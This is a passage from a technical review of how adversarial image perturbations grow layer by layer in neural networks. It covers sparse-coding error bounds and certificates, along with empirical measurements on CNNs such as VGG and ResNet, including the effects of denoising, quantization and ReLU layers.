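εᵢ = 7.5√p · εᵢ₋₁.

The constant 7.5 is the product of 5 and 3/2. The incoming error changes each active atom's response by at most ε, and the penalty shifts it by another 4ε, for a total of at most 5ε. Correcting for the overlap between active atoms can enlarge the largest error by a factor of up to 1/(1 − (s − 1)μ). Under the condition on s, (s − 1)μ is less than ⅓, so this factor is less than 3/2. The same condition keeps inactive atoms out of the code, because their responses to the remaining signal are at most 3.5ε, below the penalty of 4ε.

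Coherence therefore determines whether the theorem applies, but does not appear in the growth rate. If the proof used the exact overlap factor instead of its worst permitted value, the constant would range from 5 at μ = 0 to 7.5 at the theorem's limit on μ, so coherence could raise the growth per layer by at most half. The ratio Γmin/Γmax also disappears, because subtracting the large entries' contributions stops them from masking the small ones.

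Romano and colleagues call the sparsity condition less strict than the one for thresholding. Without noise, this is true only if Γmin/Γmax is below about two thirds. When all non-zeros are equal, the thresholding condition allows up to ½(1 + 1/μ) of them per stripe, about one and a half times as many as this condition does.

### When basis pursuit has the better bound

The table continues the earlier example, in which p = s = 4 and all non-zeros equal 1, so a full patch has norm 2. It lists the thresholding bounds only up to the layer where their guarantee ends.

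| Perturbation ε₀ | Coherence | Soft thresholding | Layered basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18, 0.86 | 0.15, 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.15, 2.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.14, 0.70 | 0.0015, 0.023, 0.34, 5.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.0015, 0.023, 0.34, 5.1 |

Basis pursuit has a clearly better bound when the perturbation is small compared with the interference. Its bound is proportional to ε₀, so it is zero for a clean signal, unlike the thresholding bound. With larger perturbations and low coherence, thresholding has the better bound from the second layer on, because its bound multiplies the incoming error by only 4 per layer, compared with 15 for basis pursuit.

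For ε₀ = 0.01, the basis pursuit bound after two layers is 2.25, which exceeds the norm of the patch itself, so an all-zero code would have a smaller error. The theorem still formally applies in deeper layers, but the penalty in the third layer would have to be 4 × 2.25 = 9. This is larger than any atom's response, so the solver would return all zeros. The guarantee would hold because an all-zero code contains no wrong atoms, but it would be useless. To keep the bound below 2 through ten layers, ε₀ would have to be smaller than about 3 × 10⁻¹².

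The bound for a classifier shows the same trade-off. In Romano and colleagues' single-layer test, which used four non-zeros, their corollary permits a perturbation of 1/(7.5 × 4), or 0.033, if μ is at most 1/11. The corresponding limit for thresholding, 0.25 − 7μ, is higher only if μ is below 0.031. The error limit of 7.5ε applies to each entry, so dividing by the square root of the number of non-zeros would be enough and would double the corollary's limit to 0.067.

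Under attack, thresholding and basis pursuit performed almost equally well with 40 atoms in 100 dimensions, which Romano and colleagues attribute to the dictionary's very low coherence. With 150 atoms, basis pursuit did visibly better. This fits the idea that coherence hurts thresholding more, but the number of atoms also changed between the two tests, so they do not isolate the effect of coherence.

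Unlike the method in the theorem, a trained network with feedback loops runs a small, fixed number of iterations instead of reaching the minimum, and it learns its penalties instead of setting them from a known error bound. The theorem also assumes the true dictionaries are known. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned dictionaries would need a separate analysis, and that the number of iterations strongly affects which filters a network learns.

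### Projection onto the multi-layer model

In layered basis pursuit, as in thresholding, each code only approximately reproduces the one before it, and these mismatches accumulate. Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, also object that the resulting codes do not describe any signal in the model, because Γ̂₁ does not equal D₂Γ̂₂.

Their alternative is a projection. Among all signals that fit the model exactly, it picks the one closest to the perturbed input Y. Such a signal can be written using the code of any layer,

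X = D₁D₂⋯DᵢΓᵢ = D⁽ⁱ⁾Γᵢ,

where D⁽ⁱ⁾ is the effective dictionary, the product of the first i dictionaries. If the perturbation has norm at most e₀ and sᵢ is the local sparsity of layer i, the error in that layer's code satisfies

‖Γ̂ᵢ − Γᵢ‖₂² ≤ 4e₀² / (1 − (2sᵢ − 1)μ(D⁽ⁱ⁾)).

This bound is the ideal solver's single-layer bound with the effective dictionary in place of D₁, and the same argument proves it. Every code is compared directly with the input, so errors do not accumulate from one layer to the next.

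Depth can still matter through μ(D⁽ⁱ⁾), because multiplying dictionaries can produce atoms that are more alike. Suppose D₁ has a coherence of 0.05 and two atoms of D₂ each combine seven atoms of D₁, with none in common. The two atoms of D₂ are perpendicular, but the corresponding effective atoms can have a normalised inner product of up to 7 × 0.05 / (1 − 6 × 0.05) = 0.5. At that value, the sparsity condition allows only one non-zero per stripe.

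The projection also satisfies the older version of the ideal solver's bound, which allows only the first layer to miss its target. That bound uses the coherence of each separate dictionary, and for s = 4 and μ = 0.05 it is 3.8e₀ after three layers. The newer bound is smaller only if the effective dictionary's coherence is below about 0.10. Both bounds apply to the same estimate, so the lack of accumulation in the newer one comes from measuring coherence differently, not from a smaller error.

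Sulam and colleagues trained a three-layer model on MNIST handwritten digits and found that the coherence of the effective dictionaries often fell with depth. The first layer's atoms were small edges and blobs, which overlap heavily when shifted, while the third layer's 1,024 atoms looked like whole digits or parts of them. Redundancy also fell, from about eight atoms per pixel to 1.3. They caution that coherence is a worst-case measure and does not mean much for practical performance. With about 15 non-zeros per digit in the deepest code, the condition requires a coherence below 0.034. The third layer's atoms probably do not meet it, because atoms that resemble digits share many strokes.

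### Computing the projection

Finding the exact projection is hard, but Sulam and colleagues give a simple approximation. It estimates the deepest code by basis pursuit over the full effective dictionary, then computes the other codes as Γ̂₂ = D₃Γ̂₃ and Γ̂₁ = D₂Γ̂₂, so the codes are exactly consistent across layers.

The projection's error bound grows towards the input, the opposite direction to layered basis pursuit. At the deepest layer it is 7.5√p · ε₀, the same as for a single layer of basis pursuit. Each step towards the input multiplies it by about √3 when the filters of neighbouring layers have similar lengths. With p = 4 and ε₀ = 0.01, the bounds for a three-layer model are 0.15 at the third and deepest layer, 0.26 at the second and 0.45 at the first. For layered basis pursuit, they are 0.15 at the first layer, 2.25 at the second and about 34 at the third. A classifier normally uses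 the deepest code, where the projection's bound is smallest.

A second version uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and refits the weights after each addition. Its bound on the Euclidean error grows by a factor of only √1.5 (about 1.22) per step towards the input, which is the most that a dictionary can stretch a code that meets the sparsity condition. But this version must be given the number of non-zeros, and its sparsity condition again depends on the smallest entry.

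Sulam and colleagues compared the projection with layer-by-layer pursuit on synthetic signals of length 200, using three dictionaries of 250, 300 and 350 atoms, and on 500 digits that they had projected onto the trained model. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and gave both methods the number of non-zeros to find. The projection recovered the codes more accurately in both tests. On the digits it made almost no mistakes in the supports, while the layered method found only a small fraction of the correct ones. The layered method had found other first-layer codes that were equally sparse and fitted the noisy image better, but the second dictionary could not reproduce them. The test favours the projection to some extent, since every digit fitted the model exactly before the noise was added, and the noise was random rather than adversarial.

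### When the model is empty

Low coherence does not guarantee that any signals fit the model. If the entries of D₂ are independent Gaussian numbers, a combination of s atoms can be zero in at most s − 1 positions, so D₂Γ₂ is dense whenever Γ₂ is sparse. Sulam and colleagues conclude that the multi-layer model with random dictionaries is empty, so the guarantees apply to no signals. They address this by making the atoms sparse. In the trained digit model, 99% of the second dictionary's entries and 99.8% of the third's were zero.

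Ordinary training does not make filters this sparse. The projection also requires a different network. Sulam and colleagues note that replacing the search for the deepest code with one thresholding step would give a convolutional network with a single ReLU, at its last layer. The earlier layers would all be linear. The non-accumulating bound therefore does not carry over to a network with a ReLU after every layer.

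### Estimating all the codes jointly

The outward multiplication uses the sparsity of the deepest code but not that of the middle codes. Aberdam, Sulam and Elad (2019), in *Multi-Layer Sparse Coding*, use both. If an entry of Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂ is known to be zero, the corresponding row of D₂ must be perpendicular to Γ₂, which gives a linear equation that the deeper code has to satisfy. Their method alternates between estimating the deepest code and estimating where the middle codes are zero.

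Suppose the deepest code has ten non-zeros in known positions, the effective atoms are perpendicular, and each measurement contains random noise of variance σ². Fitting the ten values gives an expected squared error of 10σ². If the zeros of the middle code give four independent equations in those values, only six directions remain free, and the expected squared error falls to 6σ².

The equations are informative only if several active atoms have non-zero values at a position and cancel there. Sulam and colleagues' guarantees for computing the projection assume that no such cancellation happens, so the joint method gains nothing in that setting. It can gain most with dense dictionaries, whose atoms must cancel to produce a sparse middle code. Sparse filters are then unnecessary, but few combinations of atoms cancel in enough places, and ordinary training does nothing to make a network's inputs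 have such codes. The calculated gain also relies on the noise being random, because an adversarial perturbation could lie entirely in the six free directions.

### One coherence measure for a whole network

The joint view also makes it possible to describe a network by one large dictionary. For two layers, one can look for both codes together by minimising

‖X − D₁Γ₁‖₂² + ‖Γ₁ − D₂Γ₂‖₂²

plus penalties that keep the codes sparse. Stacking the two codes into one vector turns this into ordinary sparse coding. The target is X followed by zeros. An atom dᵢ of the first layer becomes the column (dᵢ, −eᵢ), where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and an atom cⱼ of the second layer becomes (0, cⱼ).

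Murdock and Lucey (2020), in *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential*, measure the coherence of this combined dictionary by its frame potential, the sum of the squared inner products over all pairs of columns. A single pair of near-duplicate filters therefore changes the frame potential far less than it changes μ. The minimum frame potential depends only on the number of units in each layer and how the layers connect. For one dictionary of m unit-length atoms in n dimensions, with m ≥ n, the minimum is m²/n, by the same eigenvalue argument that gives the Welch bound.

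In the two-layer dictionary, the inner product between (dᵢ, −eᵢ) and (0, cⱼ) is minus the i-th entry of cⱼ. The squares of these entries sum to 1 for every second-layer atom, so the connection between the layers adds a fixed amount of coherence that no choice of filters can remove.

A skip connection, which passes a layer's input on to a later layer, can reduce the inner product between first-layer atom i and second-layer atom j to zero. If the second layer also receives X, its atoms become (fⱼ, cⱼ), and the inner product becomes dᵢᵀfⱼ − cⱼᵢ, where cⱼᵢ is the i-th entry of cⱼ. A suitable fⱼ makes the two terms cancel. With 100 inputs, 100 first-layer units, 200 second-layer units and all columns scaled to unit length, the lowest possible frame potential without the skip connection is 700. With the skip connection, perpendicular first-layer atoms and fⱼ = D₁cⱼ reduce the potential to 500.

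Murdock and Lucey found that this minimum correlates with generalisation error, the error on new images, across several residual and densely connected networks, which both use skip connections. This result concerns accuracy on clean images and does not show how a perturbation grows. The minimum also describes the best filters an architecture allows, but a trained network's filters may be far from these.

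### The encoder gap

The results for thresholding, basis pursuit and projection all bound the distance between the estimated code and the true code. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) instead compare the codes estimated from the clean and perturbed inputs, as measurements on trained networks do.

They study one layer of basis pursuit followed by a linear classifier. Let φ(x) be the code that basis pursuit returns for an input x, with penalty λ. At the solution, every active atom has an inner product of exactly ±λ with the residual x − Dφ(x), and every idle atom has one of at most λ in absolute value. The slack of atom i is

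λ − |dᵢᵀ(x − Dφ(x))|,

and it shows how far the atom is from entering the code. The encoder gap τₛ(x), a quantity that Mehta and Gray introduced in 2013, is the (s + 1)-th smallest slack. A large gap means that all but s atoms are safely idle.

In the three-atom example with λ = 0.5, the code for (1, √3) is (0, 1.5, 0) and the residual is half of d₂. The slack is 0 for d₂ and 0.25 for each of the other atoms, so τ₁ = 0.25. More generally, if a signal consists of a single atom with a weight above λ, and that atom and its most similar neighbour are the closest pair in the dictionary, the neighbour's slack is λ(1 − μ). If the angle between them were 10 degrees instead of 60, this slack would be only 0.008. In this case, higher coherence means that a smaller perturbation can change the support.

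If a perturbation v has norm at most ν and τₛ(x) > 2ν, then

‖φ(x + v) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ν / √(1 − ηₛ).

The constant ηₛ measures how much D can change the squared length of a vector with s non-zeros, and it is at most (s − 1)μ. The proof first shows that the reconstruction Dφ(x) changes by no more than the size of the perturbation. The gap then ensures that the two codes together use at most s atoms. With so few atoms, a small difference between reconstructions implies a small difference between codes.

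The requirement of 2ν can be relaxed to τₛ(x) > ν. The 2ν comes from bounding the change in the input and the change in the reconstruction by ν each and adding the two bounds. However, the residual is the projection of x onto a convex set, and such a projection never moves two points further apart, so the residual changes by at most ν. Even the relaxed condition is not necessary. In the three-atom example, the perturbation (0.3, 0) is longer than the gap of 0.25, but the support does not change.

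For s = 4 and μ = 0.05, the difference between the two codes is at most 1.08 times the perturbation. If the same held in each of five layers, the error would grow by a factor of at most 1.5, compared with 94 in the original bound for the ideal solver. But the gap in each layer would have to exceed the error entering that layer. Sulam and colleagues prove the result for only one layer and suggest extending it to several. They also warn that the coherence conditions may become prohibitive for convolutional dictionaries, and propose a local version of the gap as a possible fix.

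### Certificates from the gap

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label of a particular input. Let ρ be the classifier's margin, here the difference between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up, and c the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. The label cannot change if

ν ≤ min{ τₛ(x)/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c }.

The first term ensures that the support doesn't change, and the second ensures that the decision doesn't. Since s is not fixed in advance, one can try every value and keep the one that gives the largest radius. In practice, Sulam and colleagues replace ηₛ with the Babel function, which sums each atom's inner products with the s − 1 atoms most similar to it and takes the largest sum over all atoms. This is never larger than (s − 1)μ, which treats every pair of atoms as if it were the most similar pair.

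Sulam and colleagues' first test used 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.054, not far above the Welch bound of 0.041. They scaled the signals to unit length and discarded those with a margin below 0.05. Projected gradient descent attacks within the certified radius changed no labels, and they describe their bound as somewhat loose. The smallest margins alone limit the certified radius for the whole set to about 0.05.

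For MNIST they trained a model with 256 atoms and a penalty on ‖I − DᵀD‖², which pushes the atoms towards being perpendicular. On 200 test images, its certified accuracy (the share of images both classified correctly and certified) was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority answer with high probability. The gap certificate is deterministic, takes much less computation, and needs no change to the classifier.

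No slack can exceed λ, so the certified radius is at most λ/2. The two trained models use λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limits their certified radii to 0.1 and 0.15 for inputs of length at most 1. A larger λ allows larger radii but removes more of the code, which can reduce accuracy.

The gap is much easier to check than the assumptions of the earlier theorems. Sulam and colleagues computed it for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found positive values for suitable s. However, coherence is low partly because 256 atoms in 784 pixels can all be perpendicular, which is impossible in a layer with more filters than dimensions. The experiments also vary λ but not the strength of the orthogonality penalty, so they do not show how much of the certificate comes from low coherence.

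Sulam and colleagues also bound how much worse the model can perform on new attacked inputs than on attacked training data. For the MNIST model, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Its leading term depends on the number of parameters, about 200,000, relative to the number of training images, 60,000.

### Sparse local Lipschitz predictors

*Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) extends the idea to other models, including deep feed-forward ReLU networks. A function is sparse local Lipschitz if, for perturbations up to a certain size, a chosen set of its units stays at zero and the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the perturbation's size.

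The condition is simple for a ReLU unit. If the unit computes max(wᵀx + b, 0), no perturbation of norm ν can switch it on as long as

wᵀx + b ≤ −‖w‖₂ν.

When computing the bound, we can delete units that satisfy this from the layer. The layer then amplifies the perturbation by at most the spectral norm of the remaining weights. Deleting these units also removes their connections to the next layer, which makes that layer's weight matrix smaller.

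The reduction can be large. Suppose a layer has unit-length filters, a coherence of 0.1 and a spectral norm of 8, and each unit that might be active overlaps at most 49 others. The remaining weights then have a spectral norm of at most √(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 2.4. Over five such layers, the bound on amplification falls from 32,768 to about 85. Low coherence helps limit the reduced spectral norm here, but any other property that kept the norm as small would give the same bound. For filters longer than 1, the limit on the norm is multiplied by their length.

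Of these results, this one comes closest to the networks used in practice, because it requires neither a true code nor a different architecture. It does require many units to have inputs negative enough that the perturbation cannot turn them on. This is harder to guarantee in deeper layers, because the bound on the perturbation usually grows from layer to layer. When too few units meet the condition, the error bound returns to the product of the full spectral norms.

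## Layer-by-layer measurements in trained networks

The theory gives an upper bound on how much an error can grow. In a trained network, the error may grow much less than this bound, or grow for reasons the theory leaves out. Comparing clean and perturbed activations at each layer shows how much it actually grows.

### Denoised images

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) named the error amplification effect in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They wanted to protect Inception v3, a convolutional classifier for ImageNet photographs, by cleaning each image before classification. Their denoiser, a second network, estimated the perturbation and subtracted it. They trained it to match the clean image's pixels as closely as possible.

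At ε = 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the denoiser removed about 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy on the attacked images did not improve. The table gives the average pixel error and Inception v3's accuracy, with ε on the same scale.

| Input | Pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 76.7% |
| Clean, denoised | 0.0150 | 75.3% |
| Attacked, ε = 4 | 0.0177 | 14.5% |
| Attacked, ε = 4, denoised | 0.0140 | 20.0% |
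| Attacked, ε = 16 | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Attacked, ε = 16, denoised | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

Liao and colleagues measured the relative error at each layer in the L1 norm, averaged over 30 images attacked at ε = 16. Denoising made the error much smaller at the input, but the remaining error grew from layer to layer and was close to the undefended error at the top. Images with random Gaussian noise had a much lower error at the top layer.

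Their second denoiser was instead trained to minimise the difference between the logits (the classifier's final class scores) of the clean and denoised images. It left more pixel error than the attack had caused, but the error at the top layer was close to that of random noise, and accuracy at ε = 16 rose to 69.2%.

The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor predictor of its growth, and its direction must matter too. The first denoiser's results already suggest this. It changed clean images by 0.0150 on average, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. In images attacked at ε = 4, it left a slightly smaller error of 0.0140, but that error kept accuracy down at 20%.

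A single linear layer can produce the same pattern. Suppose it scales one direction by 8 and a perpendicular direction by 0.5. A perturbation of 0.1 in the first direction becomes 0.8, while one of 0.4 in the second becomes 0.2. The second perturbation is four times as large as the first at the input but a quarter as large at the output.

Liao and colleagues fitted a line to the change each denoiser made against the perturbation the attack had added. The pixel-trained denoiser had a slope below 1, meaning it removed only part of the perturbation. The logit-trained one overshot, with a slope above 1, and also added a good deal of other noise. They conclude that the logit-trained denoiser partly removes the attack and partly adds a perturbation of its own that helps the classifier.

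Networks with different filters can share the harmful directions. The denoiser trained on Inception v3's logits raised the accuracy of a ResNet, a network with skip connections, from 38.4% to 71.7% at ε = 16. A denoiser trained on the ResNet's own logits reached 72.9%. But some of the training attacks targeted a ResNet, which may have helped the transfer.

Liao and colleagues computed all these attacks without accounting for the denoiser. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) concludes that the defence is not robust to adversarial examples. The layer curves are still valid measurements, but the low curve for the logit-trained denoiser applies only to attacks computed this way.

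### Growth from input to output

The relative layer error at the top of a network depends on the error at the input, so comparing networks requires the ratio of the two. Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

κ = (‖δy‖ / ‖y‖) / (‖δx‖ / ‖x‖),

where x is the clean input, y is the output just before the final conversion to probabilities, and δx and δy are the changes in each. They divide by the clean values because an error that looks small in absolute terms can be serious if the network has also shrunk the signal.

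κ was computed for 16,500 ImageNet photographs with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The norm of these perturbations averaged about a thousandth of the norm of the image. κ averaged about 100 for AlexNet (range 12 to 651) and about 117 for VGG-19 (range 16 to 825).

AlexNet has eight layers with weights and VGG-19 has nineteen. If the relative error grew by the same factor at every layer, that factor would be about 1.8 in AlexNet and 1.3 in VGG-19. The total growth was therefore only slightly more in VGG-19, although it is more than twice as deep. A bound that multiplies by a fixed factor per layer would be far larger for VGG-19 than for AlexNet. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, and their layers differ in many ways besides number, but they show that depth alone is a poor predictor of the growth.

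Within one network, κ varied by a factor of about fifty between images, even though the filters, and therefore their coherence, were the same for all of them. Some of this variation comes from the attack, which finds a different direction for each image, and some comes from the image itself, which determines which units are active and the size of y.

### Rounding the activations

Engineers often store activations with only a few bits to save memory and energy. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that this rounding amplifies small perturbations inside the network, although rounding the colours of the input image defends against some attacks.

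VGG-16 and a Wide ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10, were attacked with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 8. Storing activations with 5 bits barely affected accuracy on clean images but lowered accuracy on attacked images by 25.3 points for VGG-16 and 9.2 points for the Wide ResNet. With 3 bits, the Wide ResNet's accuracy on clean images was 92.8%, compared with 94.8% at full precision, but its accuracy on attacked images fell from 39.3% to 14.1%.

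Lin and colleagues traced this loss to the size of the error at the point of rounding. They attacked 128 images with ε between 1 and 8 and computed the relative error in Euclidean norm at the output of the Wide ResNet's first layer, before and after rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the error when ε was small and increased it when ε was above 3.

Activations in these networks lie between 0 and 6, so eight evenly spaced levels are about 0.86 apart. Activations of 0.10 and 0.35 both round to 0, so their difference disappears. An activation of 0.40 rounds to 0 but one of 0.45 rounds to 0.86, so a difference of 0.05 becomes seventeen times as large.

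If activations were spread evenly over the range, rounding would not change the average absolute difference, because the rare large jumps would offset the many differences that vanish. But the Euclidean norm gives large jumps more weight, so a difference of δ between two activations would become √(0.86δ) in the root-mean-square sense, which is larger than δ whenever δ is below 0.86. The reduction at small ε must therefore come from activations that cluster away from the rounding boundaries. These are probably values at or near zero, which are common after a ReLU.

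Lin and colleagues measured the relative error at the input of every convolutional layer in VGG-16. The error rose with depth, and it rose more steeply when the network stored activations with fewer bits. They attribute this to rounding, which can remove the error in the early layers, where it is small, but enlarges it at each step in the later layers, where it has grown too large to remove. To counter this, they add a training penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1.

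Rounding makes errors grow, and the sparse coding bounds do not include this effect. The first-layer test used the same filters with and without rounding, so their coherence cannot explain the difference in results.

Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, apply the same idea to rounded weights. If rounding changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + ΔW and the attack changes its input from x to x + Δx, the output before the activation function changes by

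WΔx + ΔW x + ΔW Δx.

The middle term is present even for a clean image, so each layer adds its own error to the one it receives, much as each layer of thresholding adds interference in the theory. Song and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant of ΔW to judge how much error a layer adds. On CIFAR-10, storing all the weights of an adversarially trained network at 3-bit precision cut its clean accuracy from 87.3% to 19.8%. Giving selected layers extra bits restored it to 83.7%.

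### Growth at the ReLU layers

In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied individual channels within layers. A channel, which they call a neuron, is the set of outputs that one filter produces at all positions. Their sensitivity ratio is a channel's relative error, measured with sums of absolute values and averaged over images.

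Zhang and colleagues applied projected gradient descent to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The ratio for the most sensitive channels rose layer by layer, and faster in an ordinarily trained network than in one trained on attacked images. With Gaussian noise, the ratio in the ordinary network peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again. They suggest that early filters respond strongly to the fine-grained detail in random noise.

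They also compared the ratio before and after each ReLU in the last four convolutional layers:

| Layer | Ordinary, ε = 1 | Ordinary, ε = 8 | Adversarially trained, ε = 1 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| ReLU 10 | 2.14 | 9.96 | 0.57 | 2.52 |
| Convolution 11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| ReLU 11 | 4.26 | 9.12 | 0.68 | 3.22 |
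| Convolution 12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| ReLU 12 | 5.43 | 20.59 | 0.48 | 4.05 |
| Convolution 13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| ReLU 13 | 7.36 | 15.83 | 0.82 | 8.24 |

Every ReLU layer raises the ratio and every convolutional layer lowers it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers cause the error amplification effect and convolutional layers counteract it.

The ratio of the difference to the clean activation rises at the ReLU because the ReLU shrinks the clean activation by a larger factor than it shrinks the difference. A ReLU never pushes two values further apart, so it cannot increase the absolute difference in any channel. Some versions of VGG-16 also rescale the activations between the convolution and the ReLU. This step multiplies the difference and the clean activation by the same factor, then shifts the clean activation by a constant, so it can raise the ratio only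 if the shift makes the clean activation smaller.

Suppose a channel has the clean values (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) and the perturbed values (−0.8, −1.1, −0.9, 0.4). The absolute differences sum to 0.7 and the absolute clean values sum to 3.1, so their ratio is 0.23. After the ReLU, only the last position is non-zero. The difference falls to 0.3, but the clean sum falls to 0.1, so the ratio rises to 3.

Averaging over channels exaggerates the effect further, because channels that barely activate on clean images have very large ratios. If nine channels each have a clean sum of 1 and a difference of 1, and a tenth has a clean sum of 0.01 and a difference of 0.5, the average ratio is 5.9, while the total difference divided by the total clean activation is 1.05. This sensitivity to weakly active channels may also be why the ratio after the twelfth ReLU in the ordinary network does not rise steadily with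 ε. It is 20.60 at ε = 2, 17.29 at ε = 7 and 20.59 at ε = 8.

The fall at each convolution has a similar explanation. A filter sums over all its input channels, so a nearly inactive channel adds only its small absolute difference to the result.

The rise is still meaningful, because a ReLU that discards most of the clean signal and keeps much of the error passes a worse signal to the next layer. Maheshwari and colleagues give this as their reason for using relative errors. But in the ordinary network at ε = 8, the next convolution brings the ratio back to between 1 and 2, so the values of 10 or 20 greatly overstate the damage.

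Comparing convolutional layers only with one another avoids most of this distortion. In the ordinary network at ε = 1, the ratio rises from 0.47 at the tenth layer to 1.08 at the thirteenth, a factor of about 1.3 per layer. At ε = 8, it rises from 1.18 to 1.88, a factor of less than 1.2 per layer.

The slower growth at ε = 8 may reflect an upper limit on the ratio rather than layers removing error. If the clean and perturbed activations have equal norms, the ratio cannot exceed 2, because the norm of the difference between two vectors is at most the sum of their norms. An error already near this limit has little room to grow. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the weakening link between ε and the ratio as a sign of denoising.

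The same limit makes it hard to say how adversarial training helps. At ε = 8, the ratio more than doubles between the tenth and twelfth convolutions in the adversarially trained network, from 0.42 to 0.89, but rises by about 30% in the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network still ends with the smaller error because its error is much smaller before these layers, so its advantage must come mainly from the first nine convolutional layers.

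### Which layers to stabilise

Curves of layer error cannot tell whether the growth in a particular layer causes the wrong answer. Interventions can come closer to doing so.

Zhang and colleagues found a moderate link between a channel's sensitivity and its contribution to the wrong label. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, their rank correlation averaged 0.43 over the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Attacks aimed at different wrong labels disturbed mostly the same channels in early layers but different channels in late layers.

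They then fine-tuned the network on attacked images with an extra penalty on the absolute difference between clean and perturbed activations in the most sensitive tenth of the channels. Applying the penalty to the last six convolutional layers gave the best results. Accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack at ε = 8 was 39.6%, compared with 37.4% for adversarial training alone. Penalising all the channels gave 37.9%, and penalising a random tenth gave 35.5%.

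The gain of two points is small, and a network can lower the penalty partly by shrinking its activations overall, which does not reduce the relative error. Zhang and colleagues used the absolute measure to check the effect of the training, so their results do not rule this out.

*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that early layers matter more for robustness than later ones. The method adds adversarial noise to the hidden layers during training. It uses the gradient of the loss at each layer, which ordinary training already computes, to choose the noise for the next forward pass. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the first four layers gave the most robust network. Adding noise to only one layer helped less the deeper that layer was.

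They support this with a bound in which noise added at a layer is multiplied by the weight matrices of that layer and all later ones. Early noise passes through more matrices, so the bound on its effect is larger if the matrices stretch it. As with the sparse coding theorems, a larger bound does not prove that the effect itself is larger.

The two results are compatible. Noise added in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so they all learn to tolerate it, whereas noise added in the last layer trains only what follows. A penalty on a late layer acts on a difference that has built up over the whole network. Both results are consistent with an error that starts small and grows gradually, and neither identifies a layer that amplifies it most.

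Training with hidden noise does not help against every attack. Under projected gradient descent at ε = 8, Liu and colleagues' VGG-16, trained this way, had an accuracy of 28.9%, compared with 41.4% for a network trained on attacked images. It did better than that network against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small perturbations by optimisation, with 48.1% compared with 42.4%.

### A few large shifts

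A perturbation may grow steadily through all the layers or jump at one or two of them. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks typically produce jumps and uses this idea to detect attacked images.

Let dₖ be the squared Euclidean difference between the clean and perturbed activations at stage k of the network, divided by the number of activations there. The growth from one stage to the next is

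Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / (dₖ + 0.0001),

where the small constant prevents division by zero. They estimated the normal range of each Aₖ from three harmless changes to the image: random cropping, horizontal flipping and random noise. A growth value counts as abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations above the average for these changes.

The experiments measured error growth in four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13), each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for a total of 12 combinations. The four attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack (a standard combination of several attacks).

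On average, 87.5% of attacked images had at least one abnormal growth value, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. The averages for attacked images ranged from 81.6% for VGG-13 on ImageNet to 97.5% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The limits for abnormal growth were set using the same kinds of harmless change, so the low rate for those changes is partly built in, but the high rate for attacks is not.

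The largest Aₖ made up 70% of the sum of all the Aₖ on average, from 51% for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 to 90% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its usual position differed between datasets:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | last hidden layer to logits | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | third to fourth residual stage | fourth to fifth convolutional stage |
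| ImageNet | third to fourth residual stage | input to first convolutional stage |

These figures overstate how much of the growth happens in one place. Growth multiplies from stage to stage, so adding up the Aₖ gives large values too much weight. Suppose a network has eight transitions, one with a growth value of 25 and seven with 1.5. The largest value makes up 70% of the sum, but the other seven together multiply the squared error by about 17, compared with 25 for the largest alone.

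Dividing by the number of activations also affects which layer has the largest growth value. ResNet-18 has 512 activations in its last hidden layer and, on CIFAR-10, ten logits. If the Euclidean distance stayed the same between these layers, the growth value would be 512/10, or about 51. It would be about 5 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and about 0.5 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. This could explain why the largest growth is at the logits for CIFAR-10 and at other layers for the other two datasets.

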